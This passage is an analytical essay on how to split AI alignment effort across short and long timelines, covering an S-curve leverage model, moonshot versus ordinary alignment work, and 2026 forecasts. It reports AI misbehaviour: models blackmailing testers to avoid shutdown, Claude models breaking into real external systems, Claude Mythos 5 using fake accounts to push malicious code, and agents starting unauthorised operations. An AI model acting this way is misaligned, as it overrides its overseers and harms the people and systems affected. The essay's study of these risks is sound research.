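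| | Short-timeline worlds | Long-timeline worlds | Where effort does more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy researcher | 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0285 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10 | Long, by a factor of 3.5 |
| Hopeful researcher | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.036 | Short, by a factor of 3.5 |

The two researchers agree about when AI will arrive but should work on different timelines. The gloomy researcher should switch to short timelines if the chance of success there turns out to be above 21%, while for someone who shares the hopeful researcher's view of late AI, a chance above 6.4% is enough. This threshold depends partly on how well things would go with more time, which people also dispute.

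### Planning for the worlds where alignment succeeds

Some people use a simpler rule. They imagine that alignment has succeeded and plan for the timeline that seems most likely in that case. Jeffrey Ladish leaned toward this rule in *When you plan according to your AI timelines* (2023). Ladish gave AGI a 70% chance of arriving within 20 years, but planned strategy around a date about 30 years away, which was a very rough guess at the median among futures where people solve alignment.

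This rule weights each timeline by its probability times P, but under the S-curve the weight should be its probability times P(1 − P). With the rule's weights, the gloomy researcher would compare 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 with 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the hopeful one would compare 0.18 with 0.36. The next table shows these weights as shares.

| Weight on short-timeline worlds | Gloomy researcher | Hopeful researcher |
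|---|---|---|
| By probability alone | 60% | 60% |
| By probability × P (planning for success) | 13% | 33% |
| By probability × P(1 − P) (leverage) | 22% | 78% |

The rule is roughly right for pessimistic researchers. Optimistic researchers who follow it will focus on long-timeline worlds when most of their effort should go to short-timeline ones, because the rule gives their work full credit for long-timeline worlds that would have gone well anyway.

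A reader commenting on *When you plan according to your AI timelines* proposed the P(1 − P) weighting and asked why anyone should plan for success when the worlds that fail are the ones that need help. Another reader, Jackson Wagner, said that alignment work matters most in futures where humanity narrowly survives or narrowly fails to, just as a vote matters most in a close election. This is the same idea as the S-curve, but it doesn't identify one future to plan for. Someone pointed out to Wagner that which futures are close depends on the strategy a person is considering and on what everyone else does.

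Planning for success is a decent shortcut for people who think success is unlikely on every timeline, since 1 − P is then close to 1. If the chances of success were 2% on short timelines and 10% on long ones, the rule would favour long timelines by a factor of 3.3, and the correct weights would favour them by a factor of 3.1. The rule is badly wrong only for people who think some worlds will probably be fine.

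### Long timelines that people have to buy

Ladish had another reason for expecting success to come late. He thought that in more than 80% of the worlds where people build aligned AGI, they would first have gained more than five extra years. They might do this by agreeing to delay building AGI, or by aligning an AI of limited ability and using it to gain time to solve the rest of the problem.

If that is right, long timelines and success go together partly because of what people do early on. Ladish stressed that a 30-year plan didn't remove the urgency: "If we get that time, it's mostly because we BOUGHT it." A theorist who reads the same forecast and settles into a 30-year programme is relying on other people to secure that time.

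The two researchers disagree about which world to prepare for, but on their figures both should value delay. Moving one percentage point of probability from short timelines to long ones raises the overall chance of success by 0.45 points on the gloomy figures (50% minus 5%, times one point) and by 0.6 on the hopeful ones. Either gain is four to five times what a hundredth of a unit of alignment work would add in the world that researcher would prepare for. Nobody knows whether shifting that point of probability is harder than doing that much alignment work.

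In the sum, a year gained by delaying AI counts the same as a year in which AI progress happens to be slow. Ladish doubted that all time gained by delay would be equally useful. A treaty might hold for six years while companies stay ready to restart at any moment, which isn't a good setting for a patient search for new concepts.

Buying time is less hypothetical now than it was in 2023. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents, and that several leading figures in the industry now want slower development. This is still far less than the five years Ladish had in mind. Herd and cousin_it (2026) note in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* that people are already putting substantial money and effort into both. They debated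 which was better, and their views moved much closer together.

### Playing to your outs

Pessimists have a different argument for betting on unlikely worlds. A player who is losing badly at the card game Magic: The Gathering can stop trying to limit the damage, work out which cards (called "outs") could still win the game, and play as if one of them is coming. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) recommends this attitude to people working on AI risk. To someone who thinks early AI means certain defeat, a long timeline looks like an out.

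Ladish was answering a post from that April by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, titled *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. Yudkowsky thought humanity was very probably doomed, and suggested that people try to raise the log odds of survival. Log odds are the x of the S-curve, since x = ln(P / (1 − P)). Work that doubles the odds raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 0.01% chance only to 0.02%. The two gains are equal in log odds, so people at the bottom of the curve still have a goal they can work toward.

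However, log odds don't help us choose between timelines. Maximising the average log odds across worlds drops the factor P(1 − P) and puts 60% of the weight on short timelines, whether or not those worlds are hopeless. Yudkowsky had a different purpose, which was to help people keep working and thinking clearly when the odds are terrible.

Yudkowsky thought that clear thinking meant, in part, not pretending the world is more convenient than it is. People reason that everyone will die unless some unlikely thing is true, so they may as well assume it is. He objected that the particular miracle they pick probably won't happen, and that planning around it leaves them badly placed to use any good luck they do get.

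A slow research programme can come to depend on several such assumptions. Suppose a theorist thinks everyone is doomed unless AI takes twenty years, and so assumes that it will. For the same reason, the theorist then assumes that the theory is correct and that AI companies will adopt it. If each assumption has a 30% chance of being true given the ones before, all three hold in 2.7% of futures. The programme may still be the theorist's best option, but only if its benefit in those futures, multiplied by 0.027, is more than the expected benefit of other projects. A commenter on Ladish's essay recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can make an assumption for this reason about once before it becomes a bad idea.

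Ladish accepted the danger, but distinguished comfortable improbabilities from things that must go right for anyone to survive. It seemed legitimate to Ladish to work on one necessary part of a plan, even if the other parts probably wouldn't come together in time. This supports slow theoretical work only if that work is necessary. Magic players know what is in their deck, but several readers objected that nobody has such a list for AI. One urged anyone adopting the slogan to imagine a person screaming at them that they don't know all their outs.

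The best of these objections came from a reader who considered a different kind of out, or way for a losing card player to still win. The next few turns might be less devastating than the player fears, in which case ordinary good play beats almost any gamble on a particular card. Similarly, short-timeline worlds may be less hopeless than they look to a researcher who has given up on them, and unglamorous safety work would then be useful there.

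### Karnofsky's case for being further up the curve

Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about AI risk, is more hopeful about short-timeline worlds. In 2023 Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% even if the field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. Karnofsky thinks humanity's chance of success isn't stuck near zero and that every improvement helps.

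Karnofsky imagined success in two stages. In the first, companies would train AI systems of roughly human ability with ordinary methods and some simple precautions, such as rewarding AI watchdogs for making the best case that other AIs are dangerous. This might be enough, because systems at that level might be fairly easy to align. In the second, people would have many safe AI workers, which might solve alignment for more capable systems or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments stopped reckless developers. The process would look messy up close, but Karnofsky compared it to a bednet full of holes, which can still keep someone from getting malaria.

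The usual objections are that AI might pass human level too quickly for anybody to use it this way, or that even human-level systems will have goals of their own. Karnofsky found each of these plausible but less than 50% likely. One of his reasons for hope has since weakened. In 2023, developers trained the best models almost entirely to predict text, with a little reinforcement learning (training by reward) at the end. Karnofsky liked that approach. Training has since shifted toward rewarding results, as he guessed it would, and this gives a model more to gain from deceiving its supervisors.

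On the S-curve, a 10% chance of success in short-timeline worlds gives 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054. That is less than the gloomy researcher's 0.10 for long timelines but more than the hopeful researcher's 0.036. However, 10% was Karnofsky's lower bound for a field that didn't grow, so it understates the chance for one that has kept growing.

In *Why I support prosaic alignment*, Yair Halberstadt (2026) updates the argument in light of an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He doubts that prosaic alignment, meaning work with today's training methods, will carry over to a superintelligence that rapidly improves itself. But the AI that produced the proof had been aligned only by those methods, and it didn't do much harm along the way. If nobody arranges a slowdown, Halberstadt thinks survival will almost certainly come from asking a descendant of today's models to solve alignment. People would then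 need to keep AI manageable for perhaps two more generations, which is much easier than aligning a superintelligence themselves. They would also need to recognise a good answer, which Bowkis and colleagues expect to be hard.

### How manageable are today's systems?

Hardly anyone has published an estimate of the chance of success if AI comes early, which is required to place short timelines on the S-curve. MIRI's staff come closest, though they give a verbal judgment rather than a number. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports that MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. MIRI still hopes for a halt to AI development, so even its staff see leverage in the next few years, though not for alignment research.

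Other estimates combine how dangerous AI is with how soon it will arrive. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggesting a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. If AI capable of that has a 50% chance of arriving in that time, the risk if it does arrive is about 20%, but the 50% is an assumption that can't be checked from Hinton's figure. Hinton has also put the risk above 50%.

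In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that current AIs do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, RohanS is about 80% confident that this will last until early superintelligence, which makes the probability of both about 72%. Even if both are true, RohanS puts the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%, because of the rare inputs on which the AI behaves badly. Cotton-Barratt disagreed, and thought most of the danger comes from AIs that consistently pursue large unintended goals.

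There is more evidence about actual systems. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, including Karnofsky, concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. In March 2026, METR agreed with a similar conclusion about a newer model, partly because it had been in use for weeks without a major incident. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

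METR's reviewers also accepted that rating, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They found Anthropic's case far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

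This is weak support for the hopeful researcher. P is the chance of success with AI that could take over if it tried, and a model that is safe because it is too weak provides almost no evidence about that. Evidence that training had given the models good aims would apply better to more capable AI, but the reviewers found that part of the case lacking. The safety margin provided by the models' weakness may also be shrinking. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study covering four companies, found that AI agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations inside a company but couldn't make them hard to shut down.

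The incidents of 2026 support both sides. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. During tests, the models were told they were in a simulation but were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which is reassuring. But its earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents, which happened in January and wasn't discovered until August. Seven months would be a long delay if an AI could do lasting damage.

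In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. When the institute and Anthropic investigated, newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. If it came from training, developers can correct such faults, which raises the chance of success in short-timeline worlds, but an improvement that came from awareness might disappear outside the test.

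Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, considers current models quite well aligned, but in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) he expects the problem to get substantially harder. A commenter called Adrià, who agrees about current models, answered that alignment is on track because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as bridge builders have. Adrià thinks no single new model will be so far ahead of the rest that one mistake is fatal. The slower training that Cotra describes is what Adrià would predict, since the companies noticed failures and responded. But it doesn't show that they could recover from a failure by a far more capable system. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

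This makes it hard to defend a near-zero chance of success in short-timeline worlds, though it doesn't establish whether the chance is nearer 5% or 30%. A near-zero figure would require confidence that developers can't keep AI manageable for a little longer, that AI can't then help with alignment, and that governments won't step in. Someone can doubt each of these routes to success without being sure that they will all fail.

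### Where the S-curve can mislead

An overall 30% chance of success might mean that the outcome could go either way. Or it might mean that alignment has a 30% chance of being so easy that people almost always succeed and a 70% chance of being so hard that they almost always fail. If success is 99% likely in the easy case and 1% likely in the hard one, P(1 − P) is 0.0099 in both. The hopeful researcher's figure for short timelines then falls from 0.126 to about 0.006, and the figure for long timelines is six times as large, provided that the 90% for long timelines isn't a similar mixture.

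Karnofsky considers it plausible that aligning human-level AI is trivial and also plausible that it is fiendishly hard. If the outcome depends on luck, survival can be fairly likely without anyone's work making much difference, which is a problem for his argument. He does believe that many kinds of work would improve the odds, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

By the same reasoning, some doubt about whether short-timeline worlds can be saved isn't enough to justify favoring long-timeline ones. If the hopeful researcher gives a 50% chance to MIRI's view that nothing can save short-timeline worlds, their weight falls by half, from 0.126 to 0.063, which is still more than the 0.036 for long timelines. The researcher would have to be over 71% sure that short-timeline worlds are hopeless before long-timeline ones deserved more effort.

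The shape of the curve is also an assumption. With an S-curve based on the normal distribution, effort at 50% would do 15 times as much good as at 1%, compared with 25 times in the model above. That smaller advantage would reverse few decisions.

Thresholds can matter more, for example if a safety method is useless until it catches nearly every attempt at sabotage, or a treaty is useless until both the United States and China sign. If nobody knows how much effort it takes to cross the threshold, the S-curve can still apply. The chance of success is then the chance that the threshold lies below the effort people have made, and that chance can rise along the same kind of curve. The model fails if people know that the threshold is out of reach, as it is for Soares's 25-year piece of research in a world with only five years.

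Safety work doesn't always push x upward, either. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, describes a dispute over whether prosaic alignment does more harm than good. Critics argue that companies can't release models that misbehave, so people who fix the misbehaviour speed the companies up without making superintelligence any safer, and may remove a warning that would have led to a pause. Halberstadt replies that companies would otherwise use superficial fixes that appear to work and later fail disastrously. OpenAI and Anthropic did slow their training when models misbehaved, which gives the critics some support. Halberstadt advises people who take these jobs to choose research that could plausibly inform the alignment of superintelligence over patching the faults of existing models.

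## Whether slow AI progress would make alignment easy enough without moonshots

The hopeful researcher in the S-curve example gave AI a 90% chance of going well if it arrives late. If that estimate is right, moonshots may add little. A theory that takes fifteen years to develop can help only if AI is slow to arrive, and then other researchers will also have those fifteen years to improve today's methods. If those methods become good enough, the theory won't be needed.

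These ordinary methods include training models to behave well, testing and monitoring them, studying their internal workings, and having trusted AI systems check the work of stronger ones. The methods only have to be reliable enough by the time AI could take over, even if they don't explain what a goal is.

### What people could do with the extra years

By 2040, far more people would probably be working on alignment. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical work, and their number had been growing by 21% a year. If that growth continued for another fifteen years, there would be more than 10,000 technical workers.

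McAleese counted staff at organisations known for AI safety, so the figures leave out many academics and Chinese groups. McAleese listed 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number at 18. Other figures are probably too high. A reader at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on relevant topics. But the field has grown, with safety papers rising from 0.3% of the papers accepted by the three main machine learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. About five-sixths of the 2026 safety papers had no visible connection to an AI safety organisation or funder.

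Researchers would also have more chances to learn from mistakes. In early 2025, several leading models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company responded with some extra training examples and rewards, and that this kind of behaviour almost disappeared from its tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. The fix needed no new theory, but it was incomplete, since Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a developer in July 2026. With fifteen more years, though, developers could find and fix many more such faults.

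Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who compared alignment to bridge building, acted on this reasoning. He left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026).

Companies have commercial reasons to do some of the ordinary alignment work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) points out that almost nobody wants a model that flatters its users or cheats on its tasks, so removing these faults also improves the product.

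Governments would also have had longer to act. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but doesn't expect companies to build it without regulation. He said companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors. If AI comes late, Forethought expects a slower takeoff, in which the world is also more likely to deal with the risk of takeover without the AI safety community's involvement.

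### What a growing field does to the value of today's work

Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, a contribution made today would be worth a ten-thousandth as much if the total work were 10,000 times as large, which would seem to rule out starting early.

But nobody knows that the field will grow that much. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world takes the danger seriously and does 10,000 times as much work, and a 50% chance that the amount of work stays as it is. Compared with a future in which the field certainly stays small, a contribution today is worth

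0.5 × 1/10,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50005

The possibility of enormous growth therefore removes only about half the value of today's work. Nearly all the remaining value is in the futures where few other people join in. Averaging the two sizes first would miss this value, because it would give a field about 5,000 times as large, in which today's work would be worth almost nothing.

The example leaves out the work that a small field does over a long time. A field that never grows still does four times as much work in sixty years as in fifteen. If early work is as useful as late work, a contribution to a field that doesn't grow is worth a quarter as much over sixty years as it would be if AI were fifteen years away. The expected value therefore falls from about 0.5 to about 0.125.

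But the logarithmic rule applies to more work of the same kind, and the field isn't growing evenly. Of the 604 technical staff at active organisations on McAleese's list, 8 work at organisations devoted to agent foundations. Ten thousand more people testing language models wouldn't make a theory of agency less neglected. They might make it unnecessary by solving alignment another way, but whether they could depends on how hard alignment is.

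### From steam engines to P versus NP

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, has drawn a scale of how hard alignment might be, with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and it has been open for more than fifty years.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses rough estimates from AI models to compare the work that has gone into alignment with earlier engineering efforts. Making steam engines safe took 15,000–30,000 person-years over two centuries, about two-thirds of it by boiler inspectors. The Apollo programme and the rocketry that led to it took about 3.5 million. Alignment and related safety research has had between 3,600 and 27,000 since 2001, with a middle estimate of about 10,000. The author's gut feeling is that the work is about 10% done,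 or perhaps 20% leaving out the more routine parts. That would put the total at 50,000–100,000 person-years, more than steam engine safety but far less than Apollo.

We can use these figures to work out how long ordinary research would take. The table starts from 10,000 person-years and assumes the field has grown by 20% a year so far, so about a sixth of the total came from the past year.

| Size of the problem | Years left if the field stops growing | Years left at 20% growth | Years left at 50% growth |
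|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety (15,000–30,000 person-years) | 3–12 | 2–6 | 2–4 |
| The essay's guess (50,000–100,000) | 24–54 | 9–13 | 5–7 |
| Apollo (3.3–3.7 million) | about 2,000 | 32 | 16 |

The essay looks only five years ahead, when 20% annual growth would have taken the field from 10% done to about 25%. Its author, who assumed AI was 5 to 20 years away, found this too slow and wanted to more than double the growth rate. The same figures are reassuring for someone planning for AI in 2045, because ordinary research would finish in the late 2030s, about when a ten-year moonshot would produce its first usable results.

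If alignment takes as much work as Apollo did, research growing 20% a year would take 32 years to solve it. With only twenty years left, ordinary research could fail because too few people did it. A moonshot might provide a shortcut, but more money might also shorten the wait. Raising growth to 50% a year would halve it, and Apollo cost about $200 billion in today's prices. The estimates of past work are very uncertain, but using either end of their range changes the 32-year figure by only five or six years.

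Beyond Apollo, the scale no longer measures the amount of work. By the essay's estimate, mathematicians have spent only 3,000–6,000 person-years on P versus NP, much less than people spent on steam engine safety. The problem needs new ideas, and hiring more people doesn't reliably produce them. AI might supply some, but it does best on problems that people have stated precisely, and much of alignment hasn't been stated that way yet.

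*How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024) uses a finer scale that shows more clearly where a moonshot could be decisive. Up to level 7 of 10, some combination of careful training, AI-assisted oversight, tools for looking inside models, and experiments on dangerous but containable systems is enough. At level 8, AI capabilities jump so suddenly that lessons from weaker systems no longer apply, and people need a theory in advance. At level 9 they would have to abandon deep learning, the approach behind today's leading models, and at level 10 alignment is impossible. A theory of agency would therefore matter most at level 8, and at level 9 if it led to a different way of building AI.

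### Where researchers place alignment on the scale

Several researchers have become more hopeful, largely because of how language models have turned out. In January 2026, according to Transformer, David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further alignment progress. If he is right, ordinary methods are already close to sufficient, and a moonshot could remove only a small remaining risk.

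Leike thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable, but says today's research is on "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. Leike's team spent much of 2025 trying to supervise AI on hard tasks with no clear test of success, and made little progress.

Evan Hubinger uses Olah's scale to rate the difficulty of alignment in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. If developers only have to train away faults that are easy to detect, he thinks alignment is no harder than building the steam engine and expects them to succeed. But he thinks it could well be as hard as the Apollo program, and he says researchers have seen little evidence against this. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as solving P versus NP.

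Hubinger worries most about training AI to achieve things in the world over long periods, such as running a business, because this rewards gaining money and influence. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and in November 2025 he thought developers had barely begun such training. The good news is mostly about the part of training that worried him least, text prediction alone, where he lowered his estimate of the danger from 5–10% to 1–5% over the same period.

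*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* reports that people who think alignment is close to P versus NP in difficulty tend to believe that much current work won't help with superintelligence, and that success needs an abstract advance that hardly anyone is pursuing. The essay expresses doubt about this view because most safety work consists of adding precautions until the remaining risk is acceptable. Cryptography is an exception, and alignment could be another.

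These assessments mostly concern the next few years, so they may understate what ordinary methods could achieve by 2045, unless the extra years also bring new problems.

### Why twenty more years might not be enough

Adding researchers doesn't speed up work on every problem. If ordinary methods lack a concept that takes 25 years to develop, as in Soares's toy model, ten thousand people who join the field in 2040 won't develop it by 2045.

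The history of steam gives this argument some support. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* puts the science of thermodynamics at only 500–1,200 person-years over about sixty years, but argues that engineers probably could not have made steam engines properly safe without most of it. A small group can therefore do work that everyone else depends on. However, much of thermodynamics grew out of attempts to understand engines already in use. The ordinary study of AI systems might produce the theory it needs in the same way, without a separate moonshot.

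AI that arrives later may also be harder to align if developers build it differently. Today's models learn from human writing, so nobody has to write out human values by hand or define "diamond" for a machine that shares none of our concepts. A new kind of AI could bring those problems back. The essay's author answers that any future system could ask a language model what people want, but a system that can find this out may still not act on it.

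Developers could lose this advantage without inventing a new kind of AI. If Hubinger is right about long-term goals, twenty years of training language models to run businesses could make them more dangerous than today's models, even though both started from the same human text.

Extra years also help only if people use them for safety. Forethought warns that over a long period its movement might fizzle out, drift from its values or lose its resources. By the essay's guess, a field that stopped growing now would need 24 to 54 years to do what a growing one could do in about a decade. Companies could spend those years making AI more capable. They will fix faults that annoy customers, but they would have less commercial reason to investigate a model that hides its aims perfectly, because it would seem like an excellent product.

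Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 and, according to an old story, drove it into a wall because it had no brakes. Later builders could learn from the crash, but developers might not get a second attempt at superintelligence, even if aligning it took no more work than making steam engines safe. A theory that helped them identify the necessary safeguards in advance could therefore be valuable at the easy end of Olah's scale too.

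### What a moonshot adds if AI comes late

The chance that a moonshot makes the difference is

P(long timelines) × P(ordinary methods fail in them) × P(the moonshot then works)

Suppose there is a 30% chance of long timelines, ordinary methods fail in 60% of long-timeline worlds, and the moonshot works in 5% of the cases where they fail. The moonshot then raises the overall chance of success by 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points. If ordinary methods fail in only 20% of long-timeline worlds, it adds 0.3 points. Either gain would be a lot for a small team to achieve, but the threefold difference comes entirely from how often other researchers succeed with ordinary methods.

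Hardly anyone has estimated how often ordinary methods would fail given decades of work. The closest figures are in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025). Its estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7%, if governments cooperate to secure about ten years for intensive safety work, to 75%, if almost nobody makes an effort. *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026) recommends something like the first case, with the United States and China delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

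Replacing the 60% with Greenblatt's figures gives the moonshot a value of 0.1 points at the low end and 1.1 at the high end. The 1.1 is too generous, because a moonshot helps when people try hard and still fail. Much of the 75% risk comes from people not using methods that might have worked, and developers who ignore those methods would probably ignore a new theory too.

The 5% also needs careful interpretation, because if decades of ordinary work have failed, the problem is probably hard, which makes the moonshot less likely to work too. The next table illustrates this with invented figures for long-timeline worlds. Within each row, the figures assume that the moonshot is equally likely to work whether or not ordinary methods do.

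| Difficulty | Share of long-timeline worlds | Ordinary methods fail | Moonshot works | Moonshot makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine or easier | 40% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Apollo | 40% | 25% | 4% | 0.4% |
| P versus NP | 15% | 100% | 1% | 0.15% |
| Impossible | 5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All long-timeline worlds | 100% | 30% | about 5% | 0.55% |

The moonshot works in about 5% of long-timeline worlds, but most of those are easy worlds where ordinary methods would have been enough. In the 30% of long-timeline worlds where ordinary methods fail, it works only 1.8% of the time. Given a 30% chance of long timelines, its value is about 0.17 percentage points. Using the overall 5% success rate instead would overstate that value as 0.45 points.

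How much to lower the 5% depends on why ordinary methods fail. If alignment is hard with any approach, the moonshot will probably fail too. But if ordinary methods are unsuited to the problem, a different approach could still have a reasonable chance. If the moonshot worked 8% of the time in the P versus NP worlds, as often as in the easiest ones, its value would rise from 0.17 points to 0.48.

A funder choosing between two moonshots with the same overall chance of success should therefore prefer the one that relies less on the assumptions behind ordinary methods. A theory that works only if lessons from weak AI systems carry over to strong ones will tend to succeed where ordinary testing does, while a theory that doesn't need those lessons could still work at level 8, where testing fails.

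## How likely long timelines are

The moonshot calculation assumed a 30% chance of long timelines. At 3%, the same moonshot would be worth a tenth as much. Few forecasters give a figure for the end of 2036, ten years from now, so getting one takes some arithmetic.

### Forecasts from earlier in 2026

Ord's March forecast gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, with a median of 2038. Ord also described the forecast held at the time by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028 and his median was 2030, with at least a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. Ord split this forecast by American presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The third of those terms ends in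 January 2037, so even Kokotajlo, who is famous for short timelines, gave almost a one-in-four chance that such AI was more than ten years away.

Greenblatt, who gave full automation of AI research an even chance within five years, also gave it about a 25% chance within 2.5.

AI might be able to do most knowledge work years before people lose the ability to stop it from taking over. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He puts the probability at only 50% that, within ten years of that point, people would lose any plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. In the scenario he finds most likely, AI can do the jobs in 2031 and people lose control around 2040. A researcher trying to prevent a takeover may therefore have longer than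 a forecast of "AGI" suggests, although people might settle how that AI is built well before they lose the power to stop it.

### What changed in November

Several forecasters revised their timelines after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

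Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than twice as much research work. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must be doing four to nine times as much work. Good ideas also run out sooner at this pace, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times as much.

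Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than use a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo is on the team and had its shortest timelines in August, when he gave a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

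Both figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The team adopted a similar condition in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) began forecasting what would happen if AI advanced as fast as was technically feasible. Such forecasts leave out a large deliberate slowdown, which is one of the main ways timelines could turn out long.

The team's record is also a reason for caution. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the team now infers from METR's report. Earlier in the year, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. A surprise like November's is a good reason to expect AI sooner, but also to doubt that the model's new, narrower range covers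 everything that could happen.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed position. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel gives no probability for this prediction, so we can't tell how likely Patel thinks later dates are.

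Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI and the best-known sceptic of short timelines, has also shortened his forecast, but by less, around five years. In 2025, his median for automating all remote work was about 2045, and his median for full automation is now 2040. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

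### What time horizons measure

Much of the public evidence for fast progress comes from METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

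At that rate, by autumn 2028 AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. If the doubling time were seven months, as METR used to estimate, this would happen in mid-2030. Both dates are well before 2036, so timelines would be long only if the trend stops or measures the wrong thing.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early in the year, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. The fast growth hasn't stopped so far, since doubling every 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase each year.

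Errors in the horizons themselves matter little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that mistakes in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That is only about four months of progress, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested.

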